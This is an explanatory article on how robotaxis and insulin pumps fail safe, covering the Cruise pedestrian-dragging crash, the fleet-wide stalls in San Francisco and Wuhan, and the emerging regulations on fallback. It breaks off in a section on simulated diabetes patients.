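At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction. A pedestrian had started across the far crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently signalling to oncoming traffic. The table gives times relative to the robotaxi's first contact with her.

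| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crossing |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h (21.7 mph) without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, at 31 km/h (19.1 mph), commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h (18.6 mph) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
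| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Between the two stops the car reached 12 km/h (7.7 mph) and dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet). She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

Investigators disagree about whether the robotaxi's first impact with the pedestrian was avoidable. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, just as she landed, to prevent it. People need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. It added that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because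 the Nissan struck her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the impact.

Koopman is more critical of the car. California law requires drivers to slow for someone in a crosswalk, but the robotaxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The software also tracked her and the Nissan on paths that suggested they would collide, but it checked those paths only against the robotaxi's own route, so it did not detect the risk that she might end up in front of it.

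### How the software chose to move

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how serious the crash was and picked a response, based partly on what the car had hit and on which side. It treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a person, so a failure to recognise the pedestrian did not affect this choice, but the location of the impact did.

To locate the impact, the software looked up where it had been tracking objects just before the collision. She was so close to the car that the lidar detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. This triggered an "outermost lane stop", a milder response that takes the car out of active traffic. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, after which the car stays put.

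The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have left it where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact classification the root cause and the map a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

In the terms used for other machines, the emergency-stop trigger produced a missed trip. The brakes worked, and the car stopped for a twentieth of a second. The failure came in the next step of the fallback sequence, a pull-over that made sense only after a minor collision with nobody under the wheels. ISO's ban on returning to normal driving would not have helped, because the pull-over was part of the fallback.

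Other evidence could have overridden the classification. The car had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, then lost track of her within the previous second. A side camera had her legs in view until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

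A trigger meant for a mechanical problem ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body held back the car, a wheel spun, and the accumulated mismatch between the wheels put the car into one of its "degraded states", Cruise's term for driving with a fault. Exponent says the car then stopped immediately, but Koopman notes that Cruise's definitions specify gradual slowing in this state. The car took three seconds to stop from no more than 12 km/h, an average deceleration of at most about 1.2 m/s². According to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres) without this trigger.

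Cruise also had remote assistance staff in Arizona, who could answer a vehicle's questions or approve its next move. They had video and sound within five seconds of the impact. One recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw the car already pulling over. If the software had waited for their approval before moving, they would probably have had enough information to refuse. Waiting would have done little harm, since the car was in an outside lane beside a stopped Nissan.

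### The recall, and what happened to Cruise

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the federal road safety regulator on 2 November, covered all 950 copies of its driverless software. Cruise said the defect could appear after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day (an invented figure), they would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

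The remedy was a change to the collision detection software that, according to Cruise, would have kept the car still on 2 October. The recall report mentions no change to the map, although Koopman argues that such systems have to tolerate mapping errors because there will always be some.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of failing to disclose the pull-over at their meeting the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had played, or tried to play, the full video to officials without mentioning the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The firm found no proof that the staff meant to mislead anyone, but it had interviewed only people on Cruise's side.

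Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and later stopped all its autonomous driving, including in cars with a safety driver. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff. By January 2024 the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies looking into the matter.

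### The crashes nobody is known to have simulated

Neither investigation establishes how Cruise had tested its cars' responses to collisions before the crash. Quinn Emanuel left safety processes to engineers, and Exponent's brief excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. Stanford CIS (2024) also criticizes the heavy redaction of Exponent's analysis. The recall report describes "extensive simulation tests", but Cruise ran them in the three weeks after the crash to find out when the fault could recur.

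Driving experience was unlikely to reveal the fault in time. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, and the company's own estimate of the rate implies a 5 to 39 percent chance of at least one such collision over that distance. According to Quinn Emanuel, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car. That record suggests that the cars seldom hit people, but it contains almost no evidence of what they did afterwards.

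According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact an "insane hypothetical". The full sequence, with a second car throwing someone into the lane, was unusual, but the defect described in the recall report doesn't require a second car. Someone who trips on the crossing, or a cyclist who falls, could end up just as low and as close to the bumper.

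A useful simulation of such a fall has to keep running after first contact. A collision-avoidance test can stop there because the car has already failed. The simulated lidar also has to be blocked by the car's own bodywork. If the simulator gives the software the exact position of every object, the software will register the impact as frontal and the car will pass the test.

Fault injection avoids most of that modelling. An engineer can place a body under the simulated car, force the software to record the wrong impact location, and see whether the car moves. Testing every combination of five true positions (the four sides and underneath), four recorded locations, two types of object, and a correct or incorrect map takes 80 runs. The car should stay still in every run with someone underneath. Engineers who inject one fault at a time can easily miss the combination that matters here, a false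 side impact with a false lane edge.

The NEAR team had rehearsed a successful engine burn but not an aborted one. Cruise may similarly have tested how its cars avoid a crash more thoroughly than how they behave after one, but confirming this would require seeing its internal tests.

### The UN rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, describes two votes on identical rules. Parties to a 1958 agreement, who recognise one another's approvals, voted unanimously. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a separate 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides how much to adopt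 and can decline in writing, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, prescribes relatively little about how to stop. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, monitoring in service and a "safety case" than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is the manufacturer's documented argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the system must be able to perform safe fallback manoeuvres. A car that depends on a human backup must stop itself if that person is missing or unresponsive, according to the security vendor AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*.

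Manufacturers may support their safety case with simulation if it is credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written about the draft, explains that manufacturers must understand the limits of their simulation tools and that authorities may demand further tests. An inspector could therefore ask whether a company's simulated crashes continue past the moment of impact, though nothing in these summaries suggests that the regulation requires inspectors to ask this.

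In May 2026 the drafters also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in part of the draft with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs. "Mitigated" is more accurate, since it implies only that the risk is lower than it would have been, but it doesn't specify how low the risk must be.

That gap affects what companies have to report. The draft required them to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. In a comment of 26 April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that the text required no report under this heading if a car stopped in an unsafe place, a term the regulation leaves undefined, or came into conflict with other traffic on the way to stopping.

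By that reading, the Cruise car reached its mitigated risk condition. The injury would presumably have been reportable on other grounds. But if the same software had pulled over and missed a fallen cyclist by a few centimetres, this category would not have covered the incident. A regulator might learn of a defect from such near misses before it hurts someone. Stanford's "expected" condition would help, because it sets a standard for where the car should have stopped. The UN's working party was still reviewing guidance on the regulation in September 2026, so a narrower or wider reading remains possible.

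### Always stop, or choose how to stop

The simplest rule for a driverless car in trouble is to stop at once and stay there until a person releases it. The car can follow this rule without a map and without identifying what it has hit. Engineers can test the rule thoroughly because it has few branches, and it would have prevented the dragging. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends a limited version, in which the car waits for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

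Cruise had reasons for something more elaborate. City officials had complained for months about its cars blocking traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews, and Cruise designed its post-collision manoeuvre to reduce disruption as well as danger. Draft guidance for the UN regulation also covers unreasonable disruption of traffic. A car that stops whenever a situation is unclear would sometimes stop on tram tracks or in tunnels, and when one cause affects a whole fleet, many cars can stop at once. On the motorway in the earlier example, an immediate stop could kill the people inside.

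A driverless car can still cause harm by staying where it is after hitting someone. The robotaxi came to rest with a tyre on at least one of the pedestrian's legs. But moving it off her safely required people who could see her, and no rule that relied on the car's sensors that night would have done it well.

If being dragged and being struck from behind are about equally harmful, a car that has been in a collision should move only when another vehicle is more likely to hit it than a person is to be underneath. That will seldom be true on a slow street after contact with something that may have been a person, but it often will be after hitting a deer in the dark at 108 km/h. Cruise's software did not make this comparison on 2 October. Once it had recorded a side impact, it in effect set the chance of someone being under the car to zero.

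This favours a graded response to faults such as a lost sensor, with a simple rule that overrides it after contact at city speeds with anything other than a vehicle. The car should then stay where it is and request human help. Such collisions are rare enough that the blocked lanes would be a minor drawback. The override still requires the car to detect the collision, which the Cruise car did, and someone to respond to the request.

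## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

If the Cruise robotaxi had waited for a remote worker's approval before moving, it would probably have stayed where it was. When one car follows such a rule on a city street, it does little more than block a lane for a minute or two. The disruption is far greater with a fleet, because a single event can stop many cars that share the same roads and rely on the same remote staff. This is a common-cause failure across vehicles instead of sensors, and it happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in the Chinese city of Wuhan three months later.

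### Seven thousand dark signals

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on Saturday 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, and police directed traffic. Robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, stopped with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped before entering a junction, while others stopped in the middle of one and drivers had to swerve around them.

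Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published within days. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing, but they sometimes first send remote staff a request to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. As the outage went on, Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

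The 7,000 crossings show that the software could usually handle a dark junction. But Waymo did not publish how many requests its cars made, how long they waited or how many stopped inside a junction, so the success rate is unknown. If the cars had got stuck at 5 percent of the dark signals they reached, they would have obstructed traffic about 370 times that day.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and reports that they worked during smaller outages. A car sent a request when its software was uncertain about a junction, on the assumption that a person would soon answer. This was reasonable for a single car, but hundreds of cars could send requests within the same few minutes.

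Stanford CIS observed from pictures of the scene that some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. In that situation, the order in which staff answer the cars' requests matters. If the third car in a line sent its request first, approving it does nothing until the two in front have moved. Stanford CIS points out that remote assistance may struggle to find the right order if it treats each car as independent.

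### How a five-minute wait builds up

Suppose a fleet's remote staff can clear 80 requests a minute, and an average of 60 arrive each minute on a normal day (all the figures in this example are invented). The staff have a quarter of their time to spare. If the cars make their requests independently, more than 80 will arrive in fewer than one minute out of a hundred, so a manager who looked only at normal days would think the fleet had more than enough staff.

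A blackout then doubles the rate to 120 requests a minute. Staff can answer only 80, so the backlog grows by 40 a minute and reaches 400 cars after ten minutes. A new request then waits five minutes (400 / 80) for those ahead of it to be answered. If the rate falls back to 60, staff can reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute, so delays continue for another 20 minutes, or half an hour in total.

Waiting cars can make this worse by blocking other robotaxis. If each waiting car causes one extra request every ten minutes this way, the backlog after ten minutes is about 690 and the wait is nearly nine minutes. The backlog eventually stops growing because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request, but by then much of the fleet has stopped.

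Waymo could increase its staff by half, enough to answer 120 requests a minute, but the extra staff would have very little to do on most days. It could also halve the number of requests. It chose to reduce requests, with an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

A good argument for this change is that the check is least useful in a blackout, when cars ask the most questions. Suppose that in 10,000 crossings on a normal day, a car meets one dark signal and misreads one working signal as dark, perhaps because of glare. Half of its questions then reveal a mistake, so they are worth asking. If a blackout darkens a third of the signals, the car correctly reads about 3,333 signals as dark in 10,000 crossings and misreads fewer than one on average, so only about one question in 5,000 reveals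 a mistake.

A car could still fail to detect a red light, treat the signal as out of power, and drive into traffic that has a green light. This is most likely near the edge of the blackout, where some signals still work. The whole fleet also uses the same outage information. If it covers too large an area, every car there will proceed less cautiously at the same time, so the update removes one common cause of failure and adds another, probably smaller, one.

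The update reduces the queue but doesn't settle what a car should do if nobody answers. One remedy would be for the car to send its request before it crosses the stop line and wait there for an answer. After a minute without one, it could turn into a side street or park. A car waiting at the line still delays the drivers behind it, but it leaves the junction open to other traffic, including ambulances.

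### A test with the whole fleet in it

A simulation of one car at one junction with its signals out would probably not have revealed the problem, because the car crosses and passes the test if the simulated remote worker answers within seconds. The simulation has to include the whole fleet and a limited number of remote staff, and turn off a third of the traffic signals at once. Engineers can also use fault injection to delay every answer by five minutes and record where each car waits.

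Neither test needs realistic camera images or a detailed model of tyre grip, so both are simpler to run than most driving simulations. It is harder to estimate how often cars would request help in conditions that the company has never seen on such a scale. Smaller outages give some evidence, but they also encourage false confidence. In the example, an outage that raised requests from 60 to 79 a minute would cause almost no delay, but one that raised them to 120 would stop hundreds of cars.

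Mileage is also weak evidence of how a fleet will behave in a large blackout. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by the time of the blackout. Those miles tested individual cars at junctions many times, but a blackout across a third of the city counts as only one test of the whole fleet, however many cars are in it.

### Stopped in the fast lane in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Wuhan's police began receiving reports that robotaxis had stopped in the road and could not move. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported that some blocked fast lanes and others stood in the centre of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that robotaxis stopped in the main lanes of the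 city's Third Ring Expressway, where other vehicles rear-ended some of them.

Police attributed the Wuhan stoppage to a "system failure" and reported no injuries. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Carscoops (2026) reports around 200.

The passengers could open the doors, but many had nowhere safe to go. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a Mr Lu, whose car stopped on an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. The SOS button got him no help, and calls from the back-seat screen disconnected by themselves. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder. Lu stayed inside, not knowing where he could walk, until police and a driver from the company arrived at about 11 p.m.

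Another passenger's car showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, but the SOS call connected within seconds and the passenger got out and left, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). So the help system had not failed completely, but it may have had the same problem as Waymo's, with far more people calling than the staff could answer.

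### Two explanations for one stop

The most specific account of the cause comes from NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which draws on Nikkei Asia and Reuters. It reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers, without authorisation, ordered cars to stop where they were mid-journey to collect data. Carscoops attributes the same story to an unnamed source.

The other explanation is a lost connection. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column marking a hundred days since the outage, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Customer-service staff had also told passengers that the network was at fault. Internet Info Agency reported that the app kept showing trips as normal, which is consistent with a lost connection but also with an order to stop that bypassed the booking system.

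A Wuhan transport official promised in April that the city would publish the findings of its investigation, and NOWnews expected the final report by the end of May. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. The engineers' order is the better supported explanation because the press reports link it to the official investigation, but it is still a preliminary finding that reached the public indirectly.

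The two explanations call for different repairs. If engineers sent the order, the stop was a false trip caused by a command, not by anything detected on the road. The remedy is to control who can send such an order and to how many cars. A company could require two people to approve it, then send it to one car and check the result before sending it to ten. These checks would delay a fleet-wide stop that was necessary, for instance because hackers had taken control of the cars, so the company would still need a faster route for emergencies.

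If the link failed, the trigger was the loss of contact with the servers, but it is unclear why that should stop a car whose own sensors and brakes still work. Engineers design spacecraft to keep themselves safe and try other radios and antennas after a long silence from Earth. Similarly, a robotaxi that loses its link could keep driving to the next exit or lay-by.

Under both explanations, the cars stopped where an intact car should not. Stanford's distinction between the condition a car can attain and the one it should reach applies here. Lu's car drove itself to the shoulder after two hours, and it could have done so at the start unless something had prevented it. Making the shoulder the default destination for any stop that isn't an immediate emergency would have reduced the danger, whether the cause was an order to stop or a lost connection.

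China has since written a national standard for the safety of autonomous driving systems. The draft, completed in June 2026, requires a car to control itself sensibly with its on-board systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the final version is mandatory, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and sets requirements for when a minimal-risk strategy starts and how the car carries it out. Baidu's driving subsidiary was among the companies that drafted the standard. A rule about lost communications would help if the link failed, but it would not prevent an engineer from sending a bad order over a working link.

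### Why ten times as many cars can be seventy times as dangerous

A stopped car is in danger for as long as it stays in traffic, and when a whole fleet stops, cars have to wait while recovery crews move others. Suppose a company has five crews, each crew takes 20 minutes to reach and move a car, and a car stopped in a fast lane has a 0.01 percent chance of being hit each minute (these figures are also invented). The table shows what happens as the number of stopped cars grows.

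| Cars stopped | Average wait | Total time in traffic | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.002 |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 0.03 |
| 100 | 3.5 hours | 350 hours | 2.1 |

Going from 10 cars to 100 multiplies the total time stopped in traffic by 70, because there are ten times as many cars and each waits seven times as long. Once all the crews are busy, doubling the number of cars roughly quadruples that total. An engineer who assessed a single stop would find a 1 in 500 chance of a collision and might well accept it, but the same stop across the fleet produces about two collisions.

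The model is exaggerated in some ways because it leaves out police who help move the cars, drivers who slow down when they see a jam, and the fact that a blocked lane has little fast traffic in it. In Wuhan, the longest waits passengers reported were about two hours. But the model also leaves out the people in other vehicles and any ambulance that can't get past.

### What somebody has to check before a car moves again

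The rules give little detail on how a stopped car should get back into traffic. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what should happen after a car reaches a minimal risk condition. They deal with privately owned cars but note that fleets raise further problems, such as a shoulder too small for several vehicles.

The paper begins with a list of nearly 30 reasons for a car to stop, because the reason determines what the car needs before it can leave. Some are failures or disturbances that occur while the car is within the conditions it was designed for. These include a crash, a broken sensor, a software error, a loss of power, a dropped radio link, flash ice, fog and an object on the road. Others arise when the car reaches the limit of those conditions, for example because its sensors no longer provide reliable information. The rest are events the designers overlooked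 or underestimated.

The San Francisco blackout fits several entries on the list. A mistaken order from the car's own company has no entry and would have to count as an unforeseen event. This matters for the reset, because a remote operator who checks the car for a fault after such an order will find none.

Kröger and Brettin then set out the operator's job. The operator has to understand the situation inside and around the car, and talk to the passengers if necessary. The operator then has to establish that whatever caused the stop has completely gone, or decide whether the car can travel a short distance with a partial fault. The operator needs a plan for rejoining the traffic, may have to propose a different manoeuvre for the car's software to check, and in some cases has to switch the software off and drive. After the car moves, the operator watches how it performs and eventually hands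 control back.

Most of the information for these decisions comes from the car, which may be faulty. The operator also suddenly has to work fast, possibly after hours of uneventful monitoring and while responsible for several cars. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely under these conditions, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience. They also find it paradoxical that automated driving was meant to remove human error but now hands the hardest cases back to a human.

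Unlike the ISO standard, EU rules may let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition without human involvement, because the car's own checks, an operator or both can confirm that the cause is gone. In Germany, an operator reviews the manoeuvres the car proposes and may have to suggest another. In Switzerland, if the software cannot move the car away, only a driver who is physically present may do so.

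Kröger and Brettin find no detailed requirements for the return, and none at all for a car that still has a fault and has to leave the road. Partial faults, such as the loss of a backup power supply, are also unregulated. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual.

The requirement that the cause of a stop be gone before a car restarts also works badly for fleet-wide stops. In San Francisco the power was off for many hours, so a car that had formally entered a minimal risk condition because of a dark signal would have had to stay there until the lights came back. In Wuhan, if an order was the cause, it was gone as soon as an engineer withdrew it, but by then a passenger might have been climbing out of one car and a police officer standing in front of another. Releasing all the cars with one command would repeat the mistake of ignoring each car's surroundings. Those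 surroundings need to be checked separately for each car, so the cars would again have to queue for operators.

### Stay or move

A car in a minimal risk condition can still be stopped somewhere too dangerous to stay, so the operator sometimes has to choose between leaving it there and moving it while it is faulty. Kröger and Brettin see a strong case for moving a car that has stopped in a motorway lane, but they name three risks: the remote connection could drop halfway, the car could swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have got used to it being stationary may not expect it to move. The operator usually has more time if the car is on a hard shoulder or in a slow street.

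Suppose that moving the faulty car to the shoulder has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a collision. On the earlier figures, waiting in the lane adds 0.01 percent a minute and reaches the same risk after 50 minutes. If only one car is stranded, a crew is expected in 20 minutes and the car should stay. When a hundred cars have stopped, the average wait is three and a half hours, so most of them should move. The right decision for a car can therefore depend on how many others have stopped, which its sensors can't detect and an operator who handles one car at a time may not know.

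To study how such decisions unfold, Kröger and Brettin drew "scenario trees", which start from one cause and branch at each yes-or-no question until they reach an outcome. In most of the cases they examined, the car could reach a minimal risk condition safely. Many branches then ended with the car driving on temporarily, sometimes with part of its driving system defective. In a few, the car would have continued in violation of traffic rules or outside its design limits. The trees cover only five of the reasons on the list and came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so they are good evidence that the decisions are complicated, but not of how often each outcome would occur.

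### Keeping the car moving

One response is to build cars that stop less often. Kröger and Brettin recommend more redundancy, with backup components of different designs. They also describe proposals to let a car with a fault keep driving within narrower limits, such as at a lower speed. Waymo's update takes a similar approach by letting the car make a decision for which it used to request help.

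A car that can continue at reduced speed, drive to the next exit or pull over has more states to test and needs a rule for choosing among these options. A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong choice, as it did in the Cruise crash. Kröger and Brettin think a car could eventually do most of its own health check and plan its own return, but they expect some uncertainty will always remain and outside help will be necessary at least while such cars are new.

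### Asking someone who is there

A car could also take instructions from people nearby. Police officers were already directing traffic at dark junctions in San Francisco, and a car that could reliably interpret their gestures would have needed less remote help. In Wuhan, some of the cars had passengers who could see the road around them. Each occupied car that stops adds at least one potential helper, while the number of remote staff stays the same.

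A passenger asked to confirm that the way is clear may be asleep, drunk or too young to judge, and an empty car has nobody to ask. Passengers who want to get moving may also confirm too quickly. Someone outside might wave a car forward as a joke, or to steal what is in it. A cautious design would let anyone nearby keep a car stationary, let a passenger approve at most a slow move to the kerb, and accept instructions to enter a junction only from someone it could identify as an officer. It would have to identify officers at night and in the rain, and a mistake could send the car into cross traffic.

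### Keeping out of places where a stop is dangerous

A more restrictive proposal is to keep a car off any road where it could not stop acceptably. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to cars that people drive or assist remotely. In one example, a driverless car reaches roadworks it can't handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the software has to control the car in conditions it wasn't designed for. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

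Companies currently decide where to allow remote driving mainly by the quality of the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee a radio link well enough for this. They would permit remote operation only where a dedicated on-board system could still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre after the link fails. The safety case would then depend on equipment that the manufacturer controls and can test. The on-board system would have to do more than brake, because several of the same researchers had earlier found straight-line braking unsafe under their assumptions. They had simulated a remotely driven car braking this way on a city street with another vehicle behind it.

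Kröger and Brettin suggest a similar limit for automated driving in general. A car should not use a road where stopping would leave it at an unacceptable risk, even if it can drive there well. This would rule out many elevated roads without a shoulder. For a fleet, a regulator could go further and limit the number of cars on a stretch of road to what its shoulder can hold, or limit the whole fleet to what its remote staff can handle in a blackout.

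This makes the service worse. Roadworks are among the places where remote help is most useful, and a robotaxi that has to avoid expressways is slow on long trips. After the Wuhan outage, Chinese regulators stopped companies from adding cars, starting new tests or expanding to new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler roads, FintecDaily reports. Some users there booked and completed trips, while others waited a long time for a car that never came.

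### Which questions are worth keeping

Cars still have good reason to stop and ask before moving. Police said nobody was injured in Wuhan, even though cars stopped in fast lanes and others ran into them. The Cruise car that moved without asking severely injured a woman. A company that eliminated these questions to shorten its queue would replace traffic jams with fewer but much worse incidents.

Some questions matter much more than others, however, and a company can prioritize them. Confirming a dark signal during a known blackout is worth very little, but a car that has just hit something should wait, even for a long time, for confirmation that nobody is under it. If 2 of the 120 requests a minute in the earlier example come from cars that have been in a collision, a first-come, first-served queue makes them wait five minutes like the other cars. Moving them to the front would get them an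 answer almost at once and make the other cars wait about eight seconds longer.

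## Insulin pumps that suspend delivery: simulated patients and clinical trials

An insulin pump that stops overnight has to restart by itself, because its wearer is asleep and may be unconscious, whereas a stopped robotaxi can wait for a remote worker to release it. Researchers have tested the pump's trigger rules on simulated patients, then compared people with and without them in randomised trials. Testing of this kind is hardly possible with spacecraft or car crashes.

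People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood. A pump delivers insulin under the skin, as a steady background flow and as larger doses at meals. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which doctors usually define as below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* warns that low readings lasting two to four hours may lead to seizures, and that the body's defences against low glucose are weaker at night.

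### One night under two rules

A sensor on the arm or abdomen measures glucose every few minutes. Under the simpler rule, threshold suspend, the pump sounds an alarm when the reading falls to a set level. If the wearer doesn't respond, the pump stops insulin for up to two hours and then resumes at the programmed rate. Medtronic has sold a pump with this feature outside the United States since 2009.

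Medtronic's later MiniMed 640G uses predictive suspend, which acts earlier. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of the risk in children, the pump stops insulin when the glucose reading is no more than 70 mg/dL above the wearer's low limit and the software predicts that it will be within 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes. This pump too resumes delivery within two hours if the wearer does nothing.

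Suppose a sleeper's glucose is 120 mg/dL at 1:00 a.m. and falling by 30 an hour, and both rules use a limit of 70. Insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops, so assume that glucose falls another 20 over the next hour and then rises by 40 an hour, until an hour after delivery resumes. (These figures are invented.)

| Time | Threshold suspend (mg/dL) | Predictive suspend (mg/dL) |
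|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | 120 | 120 |
| 1:30 | 105 | 105, insulin stops |
| 2:30 | 75 | 85, lowest point |
| 2:40 | 70, insulin stops | 92 |
| 3:30 | 53 | 125, insulin resumes |
| 3:40 | 50, lowest point | 132 |
| 4:40 | 90, insulin resumes | 165 |

The predictive rule suspends insulin at 105 because a fall of 15 in the next half-hour would bring the reading to 90. It keeps the sleeper above 70 all night, while threshold suspend leaves them below 70 for an hour and a half. But the predictive rule would also have suspended insulin if the reading had been about to level off at 95 by itself, and the sleeper would have missed that insulin unnecessarily.

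The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, and its reading can lag a blood test by as much as 15 minutes, according to WTOP News' *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). The example ignores this lag. At the sleeper's rate of fall, a sensor reading of 70 mg/dL could mean a blood level of about 62. If exercise made glucose fall by 2 mg/dL a minute, the same reading could mean 40.

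### Three hundred patients made of equations

The standard simulator for testing such rules is UVA/Padova, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, describes how it links equations for glucose in the body, digestion in the stomach and gut, and insulin. It also models sensor and pump errors. The developers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing the equations' parameters from distributions that describe real people with type 1 diabetes.

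In a test, the simulated sensor passes a reading to the real algorithm, the algorithm sets the simulated pump, and the equations calculate how the insulin changes the next reading. Simulating a day for one patient takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, so simulating three months for all 300 patients would take about 15 hours. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of such algorithms, but trials in people were still required.

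The first version of the simulator underestimated hypoglycaemia, the condition a suspend rule is meant to prevent. Resalat and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, describe the corrections made in 2013. The developers changed how strongly insulin acts when glucose is low, and added glucagon, a hormone the body releases to raise glucose.

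Both these versions also treated every hour of the day alike, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2017 version let insulin sensitivity vary over the day and added the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning. That version also added a sensor error model, presumably replacing the original one. The dawn phenomenon matters to a suspend rule because a pump that stops at 4 a.m. withholds insulin just as glucose is about to rise anyway.

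Exercise was still missing in 2022, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Resalat and colleagues had used data from 20 people to build a separate virtual population that includes exercise.

### The predictions and the trials

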